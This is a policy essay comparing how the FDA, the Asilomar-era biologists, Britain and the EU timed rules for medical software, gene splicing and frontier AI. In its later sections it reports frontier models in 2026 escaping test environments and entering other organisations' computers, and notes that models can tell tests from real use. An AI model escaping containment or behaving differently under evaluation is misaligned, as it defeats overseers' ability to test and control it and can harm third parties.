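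Cortez contrasts the FDA with the FCC, which turned Powell's informal freedoms into formal rules in 2010. This was a modest success, since it took six years and Verizon was challenging the rules in court when Brito wrote. Cortez also suggests that an agency afraid of acting too early could experiment with the timing or enforcement of its rules. The FDA later tried some experiments. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes plans to move scrutiny from before sale to after it, and from individual products to the firms that make them. Congress had narrowed the agency's remit in 2016 by removing some software from the legal definition of a device.

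### Gene splicing

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her method, an early form of gene splicing (recombinant DNA technology), joined DNA from different organisms. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might carry cancer-causing genes into the population. Mertz dropped the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Her supervisor, Paul Berg, at first saw no real danger. That summer he lectured on his research in Sicily, where about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

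By 1974 other researchers had copied frog genes in bacteria, and the hazard no longer seemed remote. In July, although nobody had been hurt, Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to join a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. *Trust in Science* lists two types: creating self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to self-copying DNA.

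About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace it. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles they adopted: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to sealed facilities, or biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments could therefore go ahead with suitable precautions, and the scientists ruled out only a few.

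The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in the summer of 1976. Institutions that took its money had to set up committees to oversee the work, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains. By 1979 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control had a framework of four biosafety levels with increasingly strict precautions.

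The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research, and critics raised this gap at a public hearing in June 1976. It already mattered by then, because Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974 and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The other inventor, Stanley Cohen, said Stanford would make industrial users follow the guidelines as a condition of their licences. Local rules were another way to bind private laboratories. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered its own rules and treated the research as a matter of urban public health.

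Even funded laboratories didn't always comply. In early 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria and destroyed them only later. The mistake was apparently innocent, since the researcher had confused "approved" with "certified". The decision to continue is harder to excuse, and it suggests that commercial competition can weaken rules that depend heavily on goodwill.

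The NIH issued looser guidelines in December 1978 and relaxed them further in the following years, partly because of experience with the technology. By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the fear of an accidental release had faded. Scientists had also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* in a maximum-containment laboratory. They found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Strict containment allowed scientists to run the kind of experiment that people feared, and the result helped to show that this level of containment was unnecessary.

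The early rules had drawbacks. *Tinkering with genes and embryos* notes that the first guidelines severely restricted experiments, and that scientists became less willing to publicly suggest future research. In hindsight, much of the precaution guarded against a small danger. But the strict period lasted only a few years, so this looks like the case in which a legislature adopts a rule early, receives good news and repeals it.

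### Why one loosened and the other stayed loose

Sceptics of early rules can reasonably reply that strict rules usually last. The US environmental review law that Pethokoukis criticises has endured for decades. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, which was running out of work in the early 1980s, agreed to help oversee the transfer of genes into human patients. That was arguably a sensible use of its expertise, because experiments on patients raised new dangers, but it also shows that a regulatory body can outlast the problem it was created to address, even when the original rules are relaxed.

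The guidelines were easier to relax than most laws because the NIH had written them and could amend them without Congress. The people they inconvenienced were also the experts, who had the skill and the motive to find out whether the dangers were real. In medical software, by contrast, manufacturers knew the most about their products' failures but had little reason to gather evidence for stricter rules. Cortez notes dramatic under-reporting even under the FDA's mandatory reporting requirements. An early rule can therefore speed up learning if companies can get it relaxed by producing good evidence, but the regulator must be able to check that evidence because the companies stand to benefit from it.

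Two cases can't show how often regulators get stuck, and frontier AI differs from both. The FDA cited the huge variety of manufacturers and products when it abandoned a general policy. A regulator of frontier developers has only a few companies to watch, so it has less excuse for having no upstream rules, even if the uses of their models are even more varied. The NIH had an advantage because most early gene splicers depended on its grants. Frontier developers rely largely on private money, so a government that wants to bind them will generally need a law.

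Commercial pressure also came later in gene splicing than in AI. Cohen and Boyer both signed the 1974 letter before there was a biotechnology industry that could lose money from the pause. Frontier developers already compete for customers and investors, so their situation is more like the insulin race of 1977 than the meeting at Asilomar. A voluntary moratorium would therefore be harder to arrange and maintain now.

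Broad confidence that the laboratory work was safe came about eight years after the Berg letter. *E. coli* changed little in that time, so results from 1976 were still useful in 1982. AI developers may replace a model within months, and evidence about the old model may be of little use in judging its successor. This speed also makes the FDA's history a more worrying precedent, because its draft policy stood for almost eighteen years and an AI regulator could fall badly behind in one or two.

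Containment is perhaps the weakest part of the comparison. Biologists could study a dangerous organism in a sealed room, whereas developers make money from a model by releasing it to millions of people. Developers can test the model privately first, but models, unlike bacteria, can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. Medical software was already in wide use when it failed, but a faulty radiation machine usually harmed one patient at a time, while a fault in a frontier model can spread to every product built on it. Asilomar's organisers also kept military uses off the agenda. Their containment levels protected the public from careless scientists but would offer little protection against a customer who deliberately uses a released model to cause harm.

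## Britain: legislate once the risk is understood

Britain's policy on frontier AI began much like the FDA's policy on medical software, with existing powers and informal persuasion. But in February 2024, British ministers also set out in writing the conditions for introducing binding rules. This makes Britain the clearest case of the monitoring stance, and anyone can check the government's later conduct against those conditions.

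### Principles first

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a document that sets out proposed policy. Ministers asked existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medical devices. Ministers reasoned that AI's risks depend mostly on where and how people use it, so nearly all the oversight was downstream, at the point of use.

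The government kept this approach for most AI in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to the white paper consultation, but admitted that it suits general models badly. Businesses in many sectors use the same model, and no single regulator is responsible for the model itself. In the response's fictional example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's model trained on biased employment records. A rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm was poorly placed to find or fix the fault.

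The government therefore accepted the case for upstream rules in principle and sketched some. They would apply only to the few developers of the most capable general models. The state would identify these models by their training compute and tests of their abilities in risky areas, and would move the thresholds as the technology advanced. Possible duties covered training-data disclosure, risk management and corporate governance.

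The government said that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured". It was concerned that binding measures introduced too soon might fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. A ministerial statement on 6 February 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary records, added the risk of "undue burdens on businesses". Howell and Leicht raise largely the same concerns. Another, simpler reason for waiting was that the government did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do.

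Ministers acknowledged that voluntary measures could well prove inadequate to the risk. They noted that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more companies began developing frontier systems.

The response then said the government would consider binding duties if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the problem. Finally, it would need to be confident that a law would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

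These conditions are more than most governments that prefer to wait have offered, but they are loose. They contain no number or date, and ministers alone decide whether they have been met. Even if all of them are met, the government has promised only to consider a law. They also put the burden of proof on the case for legislating, so a minister who is unsure whether a law would work has a reason to wait. In the worked example above, treating doubt as a reason not to act made waiting a worse choice.

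### An inspectorate without powers

The government set up two bodies to monitor AI. A central team in the technology department would assess risks across the economy, keep a register of them and help regulators coordinate. Ministers gave regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. The central team and the regulators mostly monitor how organisations use AI.

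The government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests advanced models before and after release for abilities that bear on safety, weaknesses in security, and effects on society. It also does research and passes information between governments, companies and academics. If it finds a potentially dangerous ability, it discusses safeguards with the developer and tells the rest of government. It does not certify models as safe, because the government doubted that any available technique could justify doing so.

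Companies give AISI access to their systems voluntarily, and leading developers pledged priority access at the Bletchley summit. Before the summit, the technology secretary asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did, so requests without legal force can achieve something.

Access to models was harder to secure. Computer Weekly reported that by May 2024 a Commons committee on science and technology was worried by press reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Naming a developer would put pressure on it but would not give AISI access to its models. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

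AISI has nevertheless become a serious scientific body, with more than a hundred technical experts in October 2026. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported one of its findings to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. The length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than fivefold growth a year. The newest models were well above that trend.

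This is the "lab learning" that Gans contrasts with learning from use. AISI found out that models were getting better at hacking without having to wait for a wave of attacks. Its testing was not fully contained, though, since one of the incidents of summer 2026 arose in its own tests. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

### A bill promised and postponed

Labour won the general election in July 2024. Peter Kyle, its new technology secretary, had said the party would make the companies' safety commitments mandatory. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, recalls this pledge in a briefing and says the new government also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its legislative plans, the government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful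 models.

No such bill appeared. In 2025 ministers delayed it by at least a year in favour of a wider bill that would also cover copyright. When asked about planned safeguards in January 2026, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) pointed to existing law on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, and to AISI's work.

The delay caused problems even for companies that might have preferred no bill. A speaker in a Lords debate that month, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux".

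The government's reasons for waiting also seem to have changed. In 2024 it mainly said that it did not yet understand the risks. In a June 2026 debate, another speaker said that the UK feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker added that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) partly supports this critic's account. It found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on some risks, especially to national security. If growth had become the main reason for waiting, better knowledge of the risks would not by itself have led the government to legislate.

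Pressure grew in September. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan warned of a significant risk to public safety if capabilities outran the means of controlling them. Narayan listed new spending, including £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents, but said only that the government would keep monitoring and "step up our efforts where required". In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) was still keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

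### October 2026

The government's tone changed on 12 October, when Narayan (2026), in a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that it would "legislate wherever necessary". To show that laws need expert institutions behind them, he began with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed inspectors, initially four. The example also counts against his government's record, because the first inspectors had a law to enforce, whereas AISI had no frontier AI law despite having far more than four experts.

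The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out the measures that accompanied the speech. The government would extend two pilots in which AI had helped find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in public systems. It would prepare for major incidents involving AI agents and support the new field of AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. It would also "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Bill requires essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers to manage cyber threats, and one option was to add a way to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

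A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is a hostile account of the clause but a more specific one. On her reading, it would give the government:

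- broad discretion to inspect AI companies
- power to test their systems
- power to require developers to test their own models
- power to impose sanctions on those that do not comply.

Smith says these powers could reach developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. The powers are much wider than their stated purpose of investigating cyber incidents might suggest.

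The clause also differs from the plan the government sketched in 2024, which would have picked out developers by how capable their models were. As Smith describes it, whether the clause covers a developer depends on who its customers are. A modest open model inside a power station's software could be covered, while a far more capable model that no essential service used might not be. The clause therefore deals better with attacks on infrastructure than with other risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the detail is to come later, it is closer to a reserve power, which is granted now for later use, than to a rule that developers must already follow.

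The first of Smith's two main objections is that regulatory friction already delays access to models that British companies and cyber defenders need. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the European Union. These figures support her argument less than she suggests. Britain had its 7% without any frontier AI law, and even if the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference, that would be four releases in a hundred. That might still be too many for a defender who needs the newest model to find a flaw before an attacker does.

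Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. Ministers introduced the clause at the last stage when the bill could be substantially amended, which left members of both houses perhaps one real opportunity to examine it. The government had promised a frontier bill more than two years earlier. If it had published even a draft, Parliament could have taken its time over the definitions and safeguards. Drafting the law is part of preparing to act, and on this evidence Britain had done that much less well than it had prepared its scientists.

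The clause is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament.

### Ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had meanwhile started its own inquiry. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members heard on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials.

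The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The committee praises AISI but concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and it identifies ten gaps. Four concern what the state can find out: it has no statutory access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no right to evidence of safety before release and no mandatory reporting of incidents. Three concern control: there are too few controls on how developers train, contain and internally use unreleased models, no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. To address the other three, the committee wants definitions of acceptable harm, better liability and redress, and more protection for whistleblowers.

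Three of the gaps limit what AISI can do. Without statutory access, it can test only the models that companies choose to hand over, when they choose. Without a reporting duty, the state may never hear of an incident that a developer wants to keep quiet. Ministers could describe the summer's incidents to Parliament because the organisations involved had reported them. And because the state has no power to stop a model, the developer makes the final decision when it and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe. In October Narayan told companies that they should "not release the system" if they could not control the risks, but he had no power to make them comply.

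The obvious difficulty is jurisdiction, since the committee accepts that most advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Chinese developers increasingly release models openly, and a British order to stop such a model would achieve little once people had copies. These limits are a good argument for the international convention that the committee also wants, but a weaker one against a duty to report incidents, because a country can impose that duty on companies that want to sell to its hospitals and banks.

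The committee is less helpful on priorities. It proposes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation. Carrying out all five could take a government years. By Collingridge's test, statutory access and incident reporting should come early, since Parliament could easily repeal either if it proved useless. A legal definition of acceptable harm is much harder to get right.

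The nearest thing to a government reply came on 30 November, when Andy Burnham, the prime minister, appeared before senior MPs. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange; Liam Byrne chairs the committee that wrote the report. Burnham offered four principles:

- humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly
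- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories
- AI should serve the public good, with models in the hands of good actors and out of reach of bad ones.

Byrne said that the principles echoed his committee's report, and they clearly do on incident reporting and independent checks. But they are not binding. Burnham called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) likewise presents the statement as a call for nations to act together. Byrne also raised a problem with relying on goodwill, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

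### The conditions of 2024, checked against 2026

Burnham was responding to a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. In it, AISI warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing how uncertain this was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The government's conditions can now be considered one by one, using this letter and the earlier evidence.

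| Condition for considering binding duties | Evidence by the end of November 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are no longer adequate | AISI's warnings to the prime minister; the summer's incidents | Yes |
| The government has identified targeted measures that would work | Access and incident reporting are well understood, but no test can show that a model is safe | For disclosure and access, yes; for a safety standard, no |
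| Voluntary measures are unlikely to work for all relevant companies | Reported problems with access in 2024; no legal duty to disclose incidents | Largely |
| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks | The government's own admissions in 2024; the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the law "patchy and confused" and says it does not target those who create AI systems | Yes, and mostly so from the start |
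| A law would reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition | Little direct evidence either way | Disputed |

Narayan's September statement to Parliament bears on the condition about voluntary measures. He said that existing good practice, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that capable organisations, including AISI, knew of suitable precautions and had not fully applied them, much as the makers of medical devices had a standard way to synchronise clocks and did not use it. A binding duty is a normal remedy for such failures and does not require a mature science of AI risk.

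The broader test, that understanding of risk should have "matured", has not been met in any ordinary sense. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. AISI's letter also contains a lot of uncertainty. The government began to legislate anyway. It seems to have acted because of incidents and public alarm, as Cortez would have predicted from the FDA's history, rather than because experts had come to agree. Experts may never agree while each generation of models brings abilities that nobody has studied, so a government that applied the test literally could wait forever.

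Britain learned a good deal from monitoring. AISI measured how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks, gave the prime minister advice that did not come from a company, and showed how far testing still is from proving a model safe. By waiting, Britain also avoided a 2024 law based partly on training compute, a measure that has since become less reliable. Yet AISI could have learned all this, and probably more, with a legal right to see models and incident reports.

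The best reply is that compulsion might have made the companies less willing to cooperate with Britain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping the UK in touch with the US and China while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A country that depends on foreign models has less leverage than the US or the EU, and developers might have shared only what the law required. This can't be tested, but the reports of missing access in 2024 suggest that goodwill was already an uncertain basis for testing models.

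The clause was tabled six weeks after the minister's statement on the incidents, which is fast for any government. But that was 27 months after the King's Speech that promised legislation, and 32 months after the 2024 response, in which the government had already conceded that existing law left developers' responsibilities unclear. If AISI's trend held, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete grew about twentyfold between the end of 2024 and the day the clause appeared. The consultation and the secondary legislation are still to come.

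## The European Union: binding rules on model developers from 2025

The European Union already has several of the powers that the Commons committee found missing in Britain. Since August 2025 its AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them. The Act is the main example of early binding rules on model developers, although the Commission's first draft included no such rules.

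### A draft built around uses

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI applications by the risk of their intended use, so a tool for screening job applicants would carry heavy duties and a spam filter almost none. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the think tank Bruegel from the time of the negotiations, traces this structure to EU product law, which assumes that a product has a single, well-defined purpose.

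A general model has no such purpose. Its developer could truthfully say it had not built a hiring tool, and leave the duties to whichever company later turned the model into one. That company would be in much the same position as the accountancy firm in the British government's example.

Member states had already discussed some wording on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the chatbot's success made the gap hard to ignore. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for model developers themselves. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test their models, and document them for companies building on them. Bruegel gives language bias as an example of a risk that a developer can foresee without knowing how customers will use a model. OpenAI knew that GPT-4's training data was skewed towards English, because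 over 60% of websites are in English.

Bruegel welcomed these duties but found them vague, and feared that applying them in full to every developer would help the leading companies. It suggested reserving the heaviest duties for "systemic" models, as EU law already did for very large online platforms. Regulators could identify these models before release by their data, computing power or investment, and afterwards by downloads or revenue. They could also remove the label once a model was no longer systemic. Negotiators reached a deal with two tiers of this kind in December 2023, despite resistance from some member states.

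### What developers must do

Article 53 of the Act covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. AI Tech Connect's *EU AI Act GPAI Enforcement Live 2 Aug 2026*, a checklist for software builders, lists the duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. The Act exempts most free and open-source models from the first two.

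Article 51 creates the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk". These are, roughly, models capable enough that their effects could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fall just short. With 120 billion parameters it would need about 1.08 × 10^25 and cross the line.

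A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the upper tier, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises on this classification and can alert the Commission's AI Office to systemic risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is far easier than amending the law and takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object.

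Article 55 adds four duties for developers in the upper tier:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The fines also cover misleading answers and refusals of access, so the Commission can penalise a company for obstruction without proving that its model is dangerous.

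### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting the Act's broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

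A signatory in the upper tier states in a safety framework which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. For each model it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report explaining the decision. It keeps monitoring the model after release. To define "without undue delay", the Code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

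Because the science of testing is weak, the Code sets no pass mark. Developers must use the best methods available and justify their conclusions, and those methods can improve without a new law. The drawback is that each developer largely chooses its own standard of acceptable risk. A company with lax standards but good documentation could satisfy much of the Code, unless the AI Office has the staff and confidence to challenge its judgement.

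### Duties first, powers a year later

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| June 2026 | The Commission appoints the Scientific Panel |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission adopts detailed rules for inspecting models and bringing cases |
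| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers must have brought models released before August 2025 into line |

Developers therefore had legal duties for a year before the Commission could fine them for a breach. In August 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's experts until June 2026, so the panel could not raise alerts for about the first ten months.

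During that year the Commission, like Britain, had to rely on developers to offer access to their models. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August 2026.

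### Did the law come too early?

Leicht makes the best case that the EU legislated too early. The 2021 draft of the AI Act did not cover general-purpose models. Negotiators later added a compute threshold and pre-release duties, but these soon fitted poorly too, as developers turned to using more compute when running models and to frequent small releases. The Code of Practice had to make up for the poor fit.

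The first part of this history is a good argument against the 2021 draft but a weaker one against the model rules, because negotiators added those after ChatGPT had exposed the draft's mistake. The episode also counts against the view that governments should regulate only uses of AI. The 2021 draft did that, and it could not easily accommodate ChatGPT, which was released the following year. Leicht does not object to every early rule, and thinks reporting requirements, safety protocols and outside evaluations can survive a change of technical approach. Much of the Code consists of these measures.

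The compute threshold is more vulnerable. Leicht describes it as a limit on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. The Act is somewhat broader, since it counts all the computing used to improve a model before release. The table lists what this includes.

| How a developer improves a model | Does its training compute rise? |
|---|---|
| A larger first training run | Yes |
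| More reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success | Yes |
| Generating artificial text to train on | Yes |
| Cleaner data or more efficient algorithms | No, and it may fall |
| Letting the finished model calculate for longer on each question | No |
| Giving it tools, or running many copies as a team | No |

A Chinese model released in January 2025, before the duties began, shows that a count of training compute can miss a highly capable model. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models on sale, in many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that, by its own figures, used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that training, a third of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 would have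 had to use about twice that amount to bring the total up to the threshold.

The threshold can also cover models that are not at the frontier. A model that crossed it in 2023 stays in the upper tier however ordinary it becomes, unless the Commission agrees to remove it. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold with models well behind the frontier. Raising it would exclude more of these models but also more models like R1, and lowering it would do the opposite. No single threshold can fix both errors, because compute is an imperfect measure of capability.

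How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose, which is to decide which developers have the heavier duties, not to measure how dangerous a model is. Once a model is in the upper tier, its developer must assess the risks of the model as people will use it, which should include long calculations, tools and teams of agents. The largest developers train at such a scale that they are unlikely to escape these duties by falling just below the threshold. The threshold mainly misses newcomers that build capable models with modest computing power. The Commission can designate these smaller models for the upper tier, but developers below the threshold have no duty to announce themselves, so the Scientific Panel or someone else has to notice the model first.

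Compliance costs are harder to estimate. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment gave a figure of roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, but this does not cover the model rules, which did not yet exist. In the British debate, Smith cited the gap between the EU and Britain in delayed or withheld releases. That gap is a rough guide to the extra burden of being in the EU, but it reflects privacy and competition law as well as the AI Act, and it counts a short delay the same as a refusal to release.

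The upper tier's duties would probably weigh most heavily on smaller developers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the duties kept 50 specialists busy at €400,000 each a year. The annual bill would be €20 million, or 4% of the cost of a €500 million training run but 40% of a €50 million one. A small developer could manage with fewer people, but some of the work is the same for everyone. Bruegel raised this concern. The two tiers address it for small developers whose models stay below the threshold, but they do less for a European company that has just crossed it and is trying to catch up with much richer American rivals.

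### The rules that the EU delayed

The Act's delays, which critics often cite as proof that it came too early, mostly concern rules other than those for model developers. The rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, apply to those who build or use AI for those purposes, and most were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU postponed them through a package of amendments, which the Council of the EU's March 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presents as a simplification. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that one of the postponed duties, which requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027.

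The EU had planned to rely on detailed technical standards for the high-risk rules, but the standards bodies had not finished them in time. The model rules began on schedule in August 2025, and enforcement followed a year later, as planned. This is awkward for those who want governments to regulate uses rather than models, because the EU's rules on uses proved slower to put into practice. There are many more uses than frontier developers, and each use needs its own definition of good performance.

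The EU also could not have relied on its other digital laws to regulate frontier models. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires OpenAI to assess the service's risks to elections and minors, for example. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, who points out that the Digital Services Act does not govern how companies build or train models. It covers a model's effects on the public through a particular service, so it would not cover a model that did damage during testing, before the public could use it.

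### The first test, in 2026

Models caused such damage in the summer of 2026, when systems from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and entered other organisations' computers. OpenAI reported its incident to the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv. The Commission first used its powers in August, weeks after they took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

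Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting on loss of control. Its agenda, published by the European Commission, also included whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

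By then the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. In Britain a company could have refused such a request without penalty.

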